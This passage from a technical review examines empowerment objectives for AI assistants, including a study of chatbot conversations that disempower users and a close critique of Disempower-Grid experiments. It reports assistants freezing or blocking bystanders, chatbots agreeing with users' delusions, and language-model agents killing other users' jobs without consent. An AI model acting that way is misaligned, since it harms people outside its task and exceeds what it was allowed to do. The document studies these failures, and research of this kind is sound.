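A longer horizon is not a general solution. When the same researchers tested AvE with horizons from one step to 12, it opened the door for the user only with horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear only with one or two, so only two steps worked for both tasks. They suspect this was because AvE's proxy also counts some of the assistant's own freedom of movement. Whatever the cause, a designer would have had to know the tasks to find the right horizon.

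Discounting also limits how much a later loss can matter. With a discount factor of 0.7, the higher of the two that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, everything from the tenth step onwards makes up less than 3% of the total. An assistant could therefore take away most of the user's later options for a small gain now. Empower has the shortest horizon, since its link to empowerment covers only the next token. The programmer has to notice if a series of obvious lines is leading to a bad result.

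### A random stand-in for the person

AvE estimates what a person could do by simulating someone who acts at random. On an open grid, 100 random steps take a person about nine cells from the start on average. A locked gate 40 cells away would hardly affect the estimate, although someone with a reason to go there could reach it in 40 steps. The assistant would therefore concentrate on the person's immediate surroundings.

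Random simulation also favours help that suits unskilled users. A spacecraft that stays in the air under random commands is stable, so the copilot learned to stabilize it. This suited beginners at a difficult game but might have annoyed experts, who can recover from states in which random commands lead to a crash.

The variance proxy's weakness with uneven noise could also put the user in danger. A NeurIPS reviewer imagined an electric wheelchair that decides where its user should cross the road. The wheelchair would take the user through traffic rather than over a pedestrian crossing, because crossing through traffic has many more possible outcomes.

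Another reviewer pointed out that an assertive assistant may change how people behave. This matters most for methods such as ESR that learn from behaviour. If people stop attempting something because the assistant keeps overriding them, the assistant will learn from later records that they don't do it and treat this as a fact about them.

### What happens to users of chatbots

Only 38 people took part in the user studies of AvE and Empower, playing a game or solving short programming problems. Much more data exists on how assistants affect their users, but it comes from chatbots trained partly on human approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really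 their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

These things are hard to observe in a single conversation, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for them. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although this is a lenient test with only four levels.

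Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually, the chatbot agreed too readily, for example with people who believed that the government was watching them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users had the chatbot write their romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

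In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and supplies the reward in training. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

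People may prefer assistants that disempower them, which is a good reason to look for a training signal other than approval, such as empowerment. But it also weakens some of the evidence for empowerment objectives, because the clearest result of Empower's user study was that people preferred it. The evidence is also limited because the study was about programming, where Sharma and colleagues found the least disempowerment.

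Their results don't show that an empowerment objective would have prevented any of this. They did not test one, and they define disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what people are able to do. Someone who sends a chatbot's love letters could still have written their own, so their potential empowerment may not have fallen. Someone acting on a delusion may have as much influence over what happens next as someone thinking clearly, because mutual information does not depend on whether a person's beliefs are true.

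Empower's stopping rule might work better for the letters, since it would leave the unpredictable parts to the sender. But the users in these conversations asked for complete messages, and many would probably switch to an assistant that wrote them.

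## How an assistant that helps one person can take options from another

Most research on assistance by empowerment assumes that the assistant and its user are alone, or that anyone else present is an opponent. Home care rarely fits these assumptions. A carer often wants to widen what a person can do in general, which suits an empowerment objective well, but a spouse or visiting nurse may also be in the home. With this setting in mind, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first reported that an assistant could take power from one person by giving it to another in a one-page abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. The full study, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025. A 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and many more layouts.

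Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had already studied side effects on others who act in the same environment in *Be Considerate*. In their example, a gridworld workshop with shared tools, an agent keeps a tool for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so others can't finish their work. Their agent has its own task and is given information about what the others might want, whereas the assistant in Yang and colleagues' study has no task except to empower its user and is given no information about anyone's goals. Something similar can happen outside gridworlds. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that some language-model agents sharing a computing budget killed other users' jobs without consent.

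### Three agents on a grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, along with walls and boxes that block the two people. Each person heads for a goal cell and earns a point for reaching it. In most versions a new goal then appears at random. The assistant can move boxes, and in one version it can also stop the bystander from moving.

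At every step, the assistant's reward is the user's empowerment at that moment. Over an episode, it therefore tries to maximize

J_U(π) = average of Σ γ^*t* E_U(S_*t*; π),

where π is the assistant's policy, S_*t* is the state at step *t* and E_U is the user's effective empowerment. The bystander has a total of their own, J_B(π), calculated in the same way. It plays no part in the assistant's reward, and the researchers calculate it only to see what the assistant has done to the bystander.

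Bystander disempowerment is the difference

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π).

The reference policy, π_ref, is an alternative policy for the assistant in the same environment. In the experiments, it chooses actions at random. If D_B is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both calculations, so the difference comes from the assistant's behaviour.

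Neither simulated person learns while the assistant trains. For the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues first trained the user and the bystander together alongside an assistant that acted at random, so that the two would learn how the environment worked without getting used to an especially helpful or unhelpful assistant. They then fixed both policies and trained the assistant. In the revision, both people follow a path-planning algorithm. In both versions, the bystander can't ask the assistant to move and can't learn over many episodes to keep away from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people might adapt.

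### Four grids, and 110 versions of one of them

The 2025 version starts with four grids that the researchers designed by hand, which differ in what the assistant can do.

In one grid, the assistant can push and pull the boxes next to it, and it leaves a box blocking a hallway. In another, it can only push. This makes some mistakes permanent, because an agent has to stand behind a box to push it, and nobody can stand behind a box in a corner. In a third, the assistant has no body and can move any box from anywhere. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

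The revision describes what such assistants did in the layouts where they harmed the bystander most. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull used boxes from the sides of the grid to build a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, although this did not happen in every training run. An assistant without a body left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because the user never had a goal there. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the incentive to do this is stronger under goal inference than under empowerment.

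Another test used 110 versions of the hallway grid in which a person has to pick up a key before entering the goal. The versions differ in where the key and the goal are. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

For this count, Yang and colleagues compared average empowerment in the first five rounds of training, when the assistant had learned little, with the average in the last five. A layout counted as disempowering only if the user's empowerment had risen and the bystander's had fallen. The other four layouts must have failed at least one of these conditions. This rule is stricter than the definition of D_B, which has no condition about the user. An assistant that lowered both people's empowerment would meet the definition but not the rule.

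The assistant's objective ignores keys and goals, so moving them changes the two people's routes but not what the assistant is trying to do. The 110 versions are therefore closer to repeated runs of one experiment than to 110 different environments, and the figure of 106 out of 110 does not estimate how common the problem is. The repeated runs do show that the result did not depend on a particular key position. Any fall in the bystander's empowerment counted, however small, but if the falls had been chance fluctuations, about half the layouts would have shown a rise instead. Disempowerment was usually less common in the 400 layouts that the researchers later generated at random.

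### A box that could have gone elsewhere

In the hallway grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by putting the box out of the way. A small example shows why it might not do so.

Suppose the user stands at the closed end of a corridor with a box in front of them. They can't move, so their potential empowerment over three steps is zero. With the box gone, they could reach four cells, counting their own, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The bystander stands at the closed end of a separate hallway and also has 2 bits unless someone puts a box in front of them. The assistant needs five steps to move the box and can leave it either in the hallway or in an empty corner. The table gives each person's discounted total empowerment for an episode of 50 steps with γ = 0.99, the values Yang and colleagues use.

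| Where the box ends up | User's total | Bystander's total |
|---|---|---|
| Still in front of the user | 0 | 79.0 |
| In the hallway | 69.2 | 9.8 |
| In the empty corner | 69.2 | 79.0 |

If the reference assistant leaves the box where it was, D_B is 79.0 − 9.8 = 69.2 bits when the assistant puts the box in the hallway and zero when it puts it in the corner. The user's total is 69.2 in both cases, so an assistant trained on that total has no reason to choose the corner. Training it on the user's discrete, entropic or immediate choice instead would not help, because the user can do the same things wherever the assistant puts the box.

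*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) says that an objective covering one aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent with such an objective may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. This could explain why the harm was so consistent across the 110 layouts. A small advantage, such as a shorter walk, would make an otherwise indifferent assistant choose the hallway every time, whereas without one it might be expected to choose the hallway only some of the time.

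Suppose that moving the box to the corner took six steps instead of five. The user would be free one step later, and their total would fall by 1.9 bits, to 67.3. The assistant would then choose the hallway, and the bystander would lose 69.2 bits so that the user could keep 1.9. A designer could make the assistant choose the corner by adding the bystander's total to the objective with a weight of 3%. In the original example, where both moves take five steps, any weight above zero would be enough.

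The assistant would face a true trade-off if the grid had no empty corner, because it could then free the user only by blocking the hallway. It would have to choose between 69.2 bits for the user and 69.2 bits for the bystander, and would leave the box alone only if the bystander's weight was greater than the user's. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) draws the same distinction between avoidable and unavoidable side effects. A self-driving car that splashes pedestrians can usually slow down or take another road. If every road to its destination has puddles, someone has to decide how much splashing to accept in order to make the trip.

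One can tell the two cases apart by looking for another action that would serve the user equally well and the bystander better. The hallway grid has such an action, and Yang and colleagues say more generally that their assistants harmed the bystander even when reversible or mutually beneficial actions were available. Much of the harm they found can therefore occur even when the user's and bystander's goals are compatible. This is encouraging for designers, because making an assistant give some consideration to bystanders is easier than deciding whose interests should take priority.

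### Disempowered compared with what?

Whether an assistant has disempowered someone depends on the reference policy. In the trapped bystander example, an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so a trained assistant that leaves the box in place disempowers them by comparison. If the reference assistant did nothing, the bystander would be just as trapped under either policy and D_B would be zero. Yang and colleagues describe leaving the box in place as harm by omission, but it counts as harm only because they chose random action as the reference.

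Using random action as the baseline can also make a harmful assistant look good. Suppose freezing the bystander is one of ten actions, and a random assistant chooses each equally often. Since a freeze lasts three steps, the bystander spends about 27% of the time frozen (1 − 0.9³). A trained assistant that kept the bystander frozen 20% of the time would count as an improvement in this respect, although the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

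Doing nothing is not always a good reference either. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. They also warn against using the starting state as the reference, because an agent penalized for any change from that state would try to stop other people from changing things. Neither problem rules out a comparison with the case where the assistant is absent from the beginning. In Disempower-Grid, that comparison would show whether the bystander would have been better off if the user had never had an assistant.

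The size of D_B is a poor indicator of how much the loss matters. Amodei and colleagues note that the ability to cut the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because empowerment measures precision of control rather than impact. A bystander who can no longer reach one of two identical chairs may lose as many bits as one who can no longer reach their medicine.

### When harmful actions add up

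The revision's theorem is meant to say when an assistant's individual actions add up to disempowerment. It uses two totals for the bystander. V_B(*s*; π_ref) is the discounted empowerment they can expect from state *s* onwards if the assistant follows the reference policy. Q_B(*s*, *a*; π) is what they can expect if the assistant takes action *a* now and follows its learned policy afterwards. The bystander's loss from an action is

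loss(*s*, *a*) = V_B(*s*; π_ref) − Q_B(*s*, *a*; π).

The user's gain is the corresponding increase in the user's total. In Yang and colleagues' terms, *a* is a local trade-off action if the user gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B, where both thresholds are positive. This is broader than the usual meaning of "trade-off" because it compares the action with the reference policy, not the best alternative. Leaving the box in the hallway therefore counts as a trade-off, even though putting it in the empty corner would have served everyone.

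The next quantity, η, measures how much more often the learned policy chooses trade-off actions than the reference policy would in the same states. It is the sum of these differences over the states the assistant visits, with less weight on later visits, and it leaves out states where the reference policy would choose trade-off actions more often. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the weights add up to 10. If the assistant chooses trade-off actions half the time in every state, and the reference policy would choose them a fifth of the time, then η = 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3.

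According to the theorem, if everything outside these actions raises the bystander's total by at most ε, then

D_B > 0 whenever η δ_B > ε.

With η = 3 and δ_B = 2 bits, the losses come to at least 6 bits, so the bystander should end up worse off if the offsetting gains are no more than 5 bits.

Yang and colleagues treat closing a bottleneck as a special case. A bottleneck is a passage that a person must go through to reach some part of the environment. If the assistant can close it, and doing so raises the user's total and lowers the bystander's, then closing it is a trade-off action. Without noise, closing a passage that leads to *m* of the *n* states the bystander could have reached lowers the bystander's potential empowerment by log₂ [*n*/(*n* − *m*)]. In the hallway example, three of four cells lie beyond the box, so the loss is 2 bits. For a person who can reach 24 cells, losing half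 of them lowers potential empowerment by 1 bit, and losing three lowers it by only 0.19 bits.

Closing the passage may not lower a bystander's effective empowerment at all. A bystander who was certain to walk straight through had none to lose, yet closing the passage would hurt this person most.

### Losses counted more than once

The theorem's proof adds up the bystander's losses over all the steps at which the assistant takes trade-off actions. But each loss is a difference between two totals that already include everything that happens later. On average over the actions that the learned policy chooses, Q_B(*s*, *a*; π) is simply V_B(*s*; π). The average loss at the very first step is therefore

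V_B(*s*₀; π_ref) − V_B(*s*₀; π),

which, averaged over starting states, is exactly D_B. Any losses added from later steps are ones that this figure already contains.

Suppose an assistant blocks the bystander whenever they try to leave a room, and never otherwise. The bystander has 1 bit of empowerment at every step, and would have 2 bits if the reference policy took over. With γ = 0.9, their total is 10 bits under the learned policy and 20 under the reference policy, so D_B is 10. The loss at every step is also 10 bits, because switching to the reference policy would restore the second bit from then on. If every assistant action counts as a trade-off action and the reference policy never chooses one, η is 10. The theorem's sum is then 10 × 10 = 100 bits, five times the bystander's total under the reference policy.

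In this example, the theorem still reaches the right conclusion, since the bystander does lose. Whether it always does so depends on what ε includes. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits in a small room, and the reference assistant never does anything, which gives them a total of 20. The learned assistant opens a door, which raises the bystander's empowerment to 5 bits at the next step. It then closes the door for good because this helps the user. The bystander's total is now

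2 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 20 = 22.7 bits,

so they are 2.7 bits better off than if the assistant had done nothing.

Closing the door nevertheless counts as a large loss. If the reference assistant took over while the door was open, it would leave it open forever, and the bystander's total from that point would be 50 bits instead of 23. The loss is 27 bits, or 24.3 after discounting for the one step that has passed. Measured the same way, the offsetting gain from opening the door is only 2.7 bits, because the total used for the gain already reflects that the door will soon close. Since 24.3 is greater than 2.7, the theorem would wrongly imply that the assistant had disempowered the bystander.

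The proof avoids this error by letting ε cover the part of the difference that the trade-off actions don't explain. In the door example, that remainder is 27 bits, so the condition fails, as it should. But anyone who knows that the remainder is smaller than the losses already knows that the bystander loses overall. On this reading, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about offsetting gains, and the theorem can't be used to predict disempowerment from a list of harmful actions.

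The performance difference lemma, a standard result, gives the correct way to add up the effects, counting each future loss once, against the action that caused it. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a short proof. An action's advantage is the change in the bystander's total if the assistant departs from the reference policy for that action only and then returns to it. The discounted advantages of the learned policy's actions, in the states it visits, sum to exactly the difference between the two policies' totals. Opening the door has an advantage of 27 bits, since the reference policy would then leave it open. Closing it has a discounted advantage of −24.3 bits, so the sum is 2.7 bits.

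Sun's lemma assumes that the reward for being in a state and taking an action is the same under both policies. The definition of bystander disempowerment does not meet this assumption, because a person's empowerment in a given state depends on what the assistant will do over the next few steps. This calls for a second term:

D_B = −Σ γ^*t* A_ref(S_*t*, *a*_*t*) + Σ γ^*t* [E_B(S_*t*; π_ref) − E_B(S_*t*; π)].

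Both sums are averages over runs of the learned policy, and A_ref is the advantage, calculated with the bystander's empowerment under the reference policy. The first sum measures the harm the assistant does by bringing about worse states, such as one with a box in the hallway. The second measures the harm from how it behaves in the states it reaches. For the assistant that stepped in the bystander's way, all the harm is in the second sum, which is 10 × 1 = 10 bits.

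### What Disempower-Grid measures

The experiments estimate D_B instead of calculating it exactly. Disempower-Grid's estimator measures only how much information a person's first move gives about their position three steps later, when everyone otherwise acts at random. Without a substitute like this, the definition would show almost no disempowerment anywhere in the 2026 revision, because a bystander on a planned route has an effective empowerment close to zero whatever the assistant does.

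Because the simulated assistant acts at random even when the researchers are evaluating its learned policy, the estimator captures only the harm in the first sum. An assistant that leaves a box in the hallway lowers the estimate, because the box is there when the simulation starts. One that stands nearby, ready to block the bystander, hardly lowers it, because the simulated assistant usually moves away or does something else. Yang and colleagues introduce disempowerment with a diagram in which the bystander's actions lead to different states under the reference policy but all lead to the same state under the learned one. Their estimator can detect this only if something in the current state, such as a box, causes it. Their reported rates of disempowerment may therefore miss some of the harm. The estimator can also miss good behaviour, such as an assistant always moving aside when the bystander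 approaches.

The one advantage of this simplification is that Sun's lemma applies to the estimate without the second term. The simulated assistant always acts at random, so the estimate depends only on the state.

The estimator also gives most weight to what is right next to a person. Suppose the bystander stands at the closed end of a long hallway and has five possible actions, two of which would move them along it. The table shows how a box at different distances affects their empowerment, assuming the assistant is too far away to move the box.

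| Position of the box | Cells within three steps | Potential empowerment | Disempower-Grid's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 4 | 2 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Three cells away | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Two cells away | 2 | 1 bit | 0.06 bits |
| Next to the bystander | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A box three cells away lowers potential empowerment by 21% but the estimate by only 5%, because a person who moves at random seldom gets that far. A box four cells away has no effect on either number, even if it cuts the bystander off from the rest of the grid. On a five-by-five grid, people are seldom far from an obstacle for long, so totals for a whole episode would later include some of this harm.

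Freezing has the opposite problem. If the simulation keeps a freeze in force, a frozen bystander's first move has no effect and their estimated empowerment is zero, however soon the freeze will end. But a bystander with one step of the freeze left would still have two free moves within the horizon. On an open grid, two moves can reach 13 cells, for a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits.

The assistant's training reward comes from the same estimator, applied to the user, so it also gives little weight to much of what the user might want to do a few steps later.

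## How layout, the assistant's abilities and its objective change the harm to bystanders

The hallway grid and its 110 versions showed that an assistant can take options from a bystander, but Yang and colleagues had designed that grid by hand to make the effect visible. For the 2026 revision, they wrote a program to generate 400 five-by-five layouts, 100 for each of the four levels of assistant ability in the hand-designed grids. Only the two weaker assistants have bodies.

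Yang and colleagues trained assistants on these layouts with one of two objectives. The first was the user's empowerment. They call the second "goal inference", but they give the assistant the user's goal, so the results leave out the errors that real goal inference makes, such as helping with the wrong door.

The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, compared with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues tested the differences with chi-square tests. The last two columns give the test results calculated from these counts, without a correction for small samples. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the objective had no effect.

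| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% | 14.8 | 0.0001 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% | 100.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 100 layouts behind each rate, the standard errors are between two and five percentage points.

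An ordinary chi-square test assumes independent observations, so it isn't quite right for this comparison, which used the same layouts for both objectives. For paired yes-or-no results, *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two results differ. The rates don't show how many layouts those were, but they limit the possible number. For the assistant that can move any box, the difference is significant however the results were paired, because p is 0.004 even in the least favourable case, where no layout was harmful under both objectives. With freezing, the evidence is very strong in every case. For the assistant that can only push, the difference would be significant (p = 0.03) only if goal inference harmed the bystander in every layout where empowerment did. A single exception would raise p to 0.07.

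### When the objective makes a difference

The choice of objective clearly mattered only for the two assistants without bodies, probably because a weak assistant has few ways to help. If a box traps the user and the assistant can push it in only one direction, both objectives lead to the same push. An assistant that can move any box can usually free the user in several ways, so the objective determines which one it chooses.

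The objective may still matter for weak assistants. For the assistant that could only push, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between objectives runs from about 8 points in favour of goal inference to 20 points in favour of empowerment. For the assistant that could move any box, the difference was 27 points. That is 21 points larger than for the pushing assistant, with a margin of error of 19, so the evidence that ability changes the effect of the objective is fairly weak for assistants that can't freeze people.

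These results also complicate the case against goal-agnostic objectives. At every level of ability, an assistant that knew exactly what the user wanted harmed the bystander at least as often as one that knew nothing about the user's goal. Neither the user's task reward nor the user's empowerment accounts for the bystander. But an assistant could also harm the bystander less often by doing less for the user, so the rates alone can't show which assistant has the better trade-off between help and harm.

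### More ability without more harm

Under empowerment, the rate rose from 43% to 56% when the assistant gained the ability to pull, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.07). It then fell to 31% for the assistant that could move any box, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). Yang and colleagues suggest that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant can help the user while doing less unintended harm to the bystander.

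This is a hypothesis, and the experiment can't distinguish it from a simpler one. The rate fell at the point where the assistant lost its body, and it may have fallen only because an assistant without a body can't block the bystander. In both of the examples that Yang and colleagues give of harm by embodied assistants, the assistant gets in the way, either by standing on the bystander's goal or by waiting in a narrow gap.

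Losing the body can't fully explain the change, because under goal inference the rate fell only from 61% to 58%. Another factor may be boxes like the one that trapped a bystander in a corner where the user never had a goal. An assistant that pursues only the user's goals gains nothing by moving such a box, but one that maximizes the user's empowerment does whenever the user comes within three steps of it, because the box then limits where the user could go. On a small grid this would happen often, and the bystander would sometimes benefit by accident.

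An older experiment also found that greater ability can either increase or reduce conflict. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) compared two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Agents with larger neural networks attacked each other more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The paper's explanation is that larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

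The same reasoning may apply to Disempower-Grid, although network size is a different kind of ability from being able to pull a box. A more capable assistant will do less harm if the best way to help the user spares the bystander but requires more control over the boxes, and more harm if the best way is to immobilize the bystander and the added ability makes that possible.

### Why one assistant froze the bystander

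Adding the freeze action raised the rate under goal inference from 58% to 96%. Under empowerment the rate fell from 31% to 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal inference creates a stronger incentive to freeze, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Under goal inference, the assistant can gain by freezing a bystander who would delay the user. If the user earns one point on reaching the goal and γ is 0.99, arriving in four steps earns 0.961 points after discounting. Waiting two steps for the bystander to pass reduces this to 0.941. The gain of 0.02 points is enough to justify a freeze because the assistant's objective doesn't count the bystander's lost moves. Once the user's path is clear of boxes, keeping the bystander away may also be the only way left to make the next point come sooner. An assistant that maximizes empowerment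 can keep moving boxes to give the user more room, and it loses a turn for this each time it freezes someone.

Even so, in the 2025 version's hand-designed grid, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. Judging by the 100 generated layouts, this grid may have been unusual, or freezing may have happened in some of those layouts without adding to the number of harmful ones.

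The beam in Gathering works much like a freeze. Hitting a rival earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful. They also fired more if they gave more weight to later rewards, since the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. In Disempower-Grid, the scarce resource is space, because three agents and several boxes share a five-by-five grid. A goal-driven assistant in a larger room might have much less reason to freeze anyone.

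### Bottlenecks in the layout and bottlenecks the assistant makes

In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues attributed disempowerment mostly to the layout. They said it requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person or embodied assistant can pass through at a time. The four exceptions among the 110 versions of the hallway grid seemed to confirm this. In each, the goal was in the hallway, which they said prevented the assistant from pushing the box there. They concluded that the harm came from how an assistant could manipulate the space, not from any conflict between the two people's goals.

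The revision treats disempowerment as depending on the assistant's policy as well as the environment. Closing a bottleneck is now a special case of its theorem about harmful actions. The strongest evidence for the change comes from testing both objectives on the same 100 layouts. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the two objectives led to different results in at least 69 layouts, so no feature of the layout alone could have predicted both results.

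The examples of harm also support the revision. Freezing and standing on someone's goal can both cause harm on an open floor. The assistant that waited in a narrow gap did use a bottleneck, but it had built the gap itself, so a designer who checked the starting layout for hallways would have missed it.

The layout still matters a great deal. With the objective and abilities held constant, the empowerment assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander in 31 of the 100 layouts. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, found a similar effect in the cooking game Overcooked. They used a neural network trained on hand-designed kitchens to generate new ones, repaired any kitchen in which the two cooks couldn't complete the task, and searched for those that led to the most varied division of work. In some kitchens, the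 ingredients, pot and serving counter lay along a narrow corridor, and the cook inside it did everything. In others, both cooks could reach everything easily and shared the work almost equally. Both cooks' plans came from the same planning method in all of these simulations. An online study with human players also found large differences between kitchens, although the robot ran the same algorithm in all of them.

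Bottlenecks may well make harm more likely without being necessary for it. One could check this by comparing the rate of harm in layouts where a single box could cut the grid in two with the rate in the rest of the 400. A search like the one Fontaine and colleagues used would be more informative, because it could target the layouts that matter most, those in which the user gains as much as possible while the bystander loses either a lot or nothing. Random generation may produce few of these.

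### What a rate near one half means

The rates in the table are hard to interpret without knowing how large the losses were, because Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss above zero. In the 2025 version, they reported that under another objective the bystander's empowerment in one group of layouts averaged 0.59% below the random baseline, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. A loss of that size in a single layout would still meet the definition.

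If a trained assistant had no real effect on the bystander, it would still come out worse about half the time, because the researchers estimate empowerment from random simulations and the two totals would almost never be equal. In 100 layouts, chance alone would usually produce a rate between 40% and 60%. Four of the table's eight rates (43%, 49%, 56% and 58%) are in this range. The 61% is just outside it, but one such result among eight would not be surprising.

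This doesn't mean that the assistants were harmless in those conditions. A rate of 50% could also come from 50 layouts with severe losses and 50 with large gains. If a layout without a real effect is equally likely to register as a loss or a gain, then a rate of *r*% means that

real gains − real losses = 100 − 2*r*

out of 100 layouts, apart from sampling error. At 56%, real losses outnumber real gains by 12. This fits 12 harmful layouts and 88 neutral ones, but it also fits 56 harmful layouts and 44 beneficial ones.

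For the rate of 96%, the same formula gives 92 more real losses than real gains, so the assistant must have harmed the bystander in at least 92 layouts. The rate of 27% is too low for an assistant with no effect. Real gains outnumber real losses by 46, so the bystander may have been better off with the trained assistant than with the random one in 46 to 73 layouts, and worse off in 0 to 27.

A bystander can gain in most layouts and still lose on average. For example, if the bystander lost 3 bits in each of 27 layouts and gained 0.5 bits in each of the other 73, the average change would be a loss of about 0.45 bits. Judging the overall harm would require knowing the size of the gain or loss in each layout, with its margin of error.

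The size of a loss in bits still wouldn't show how much it mattered to the bystander's task. When the assistant stands on the bystander's goal, the bystander can earn no more points, because a new goal appears only after they reach the old one. But their empowerment may hardly change. On an open grid, a bystander with five actions can reach 25 cells in three steps. If the assistant stands still in a neighbouring cell, three of these are out of reach and potential empowerment falls from 4.64 bits to 4.46, a 4% drop. Disempower-Grid's estimate would probably fall less, because it simulates an assistant that wanders off. In the layout where the assistant stood on the goal, most of the measured loss presumably came from the boxes around the goal.

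### Compared with a random assistant

The claim that an assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts also depends on comparing that assistant with a random one. Researchers who study side effects more often compare what the agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, calls this the most sensible baseline for judging a completed episode in a simulation, though it notes that every baseline has some disadvantage. When events are partly random, it runs the simulation several times with and without the agent's actions and compares the two sets of outcomes.

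Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, say that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the agent. By this standard, doing nothing is a poor baseline for a self-driving car on a motorway but usually a good one for a cleaning robot. An assistant that moves boxes is much more like the cleaning robot. An assistant that acts at random isn't a safe baseline, because it may push a box in front of someone at any moment.

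The choice of baseline matters most in the table's last row, if the random assistant can also freeze the bystander. A trained assistant that seldom uses the freeze will then look good even if it harms the bystander in other ways. The low rate under empowerment may partly reflect this comparison, and it doesn't show that it is safe to let such an assistant freeze people. The same baseline makes the result under goal inference more alarming, because the trained assistant did worse than random in 96% of layouts even though the random assistant itself hindered the bystander considerably.

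The trapped bystander shows the opposite effect, because leaving them in the corner counts as a loss only when compared with the random assistant. An idle baseline could therefore raise some of the rates in the table and lower others. It might also change the order of the two objectives at the lower levels of ability, where their rates are close.

An assistant with a body can affect people even when idle, for example by standing in a doorway. Lindner and colleagues point out that an early proposal accounted for this by comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. This comparison would be easy to run in Disempower-Grid, because the boxes don't move by themselves and the two people would follow the same planning algorithm.

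### Trapped users and people who never adapt

The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a place where boxes can trap them, which gives the assistant something to do. The 2025 version used a trapped user for the same reason, and to make the contrast between the user's gain and the bystander's loss as clear as possible. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment can occur without a trapped user. But when the user is trapped, the assistant often has to move boxes near the start of an episode, and those boxes may then block the bystander. If the user could already move freely, the assistant might do less harm because it would have less reason to move anything, or more because keeping the bystander away would be the most useful thing left for it to do.

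The size of the grid also affects the measured harm. Two different cells chosen at random on a five-by-five grid are 3.3 steps apart on average, if nothing is in the way. Disempower-Grid measures empowerment three steps ahead, so a box that the assistant moves away from the user is likely to land within the bystander's horizon. On a 20-by-20 grid, the average distance would be 13.3 steps, and most boxes would be too far from the bystander to affect the measurement. The rates of 27% to 96% therefore describe small, cluttered rooms with a user who is likely to need help. They are useful for comparing objectives and abilities, but not for estimating how often assistants would disempower bystanders in homes or offices.

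The simulated people also keep following the same planning algorithm whatever the assistant does. In Gathering, where both players were learning, agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked each other less. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* attributes this to the extra experience improving agents' ability to dodge the beam more than their ability to aim it. A bystander who could learn might avoid some of the harm in Disempower-Grid, for example by waiting until the assistant was busy elsewhere.

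But adapting can itself harm the bystander. If the assistant freezes the bystander every time they approach the user, a bystander who learns quickly will stop approaching. The assistant would then rarely use the freeze, and anyone measuring harm by counting freezes would miss that the bystander could no longer use that part of the room.

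## Changes to the objective meant to prevent these side effects

The simplest way to make an assistant spare the bystander is to reward it for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

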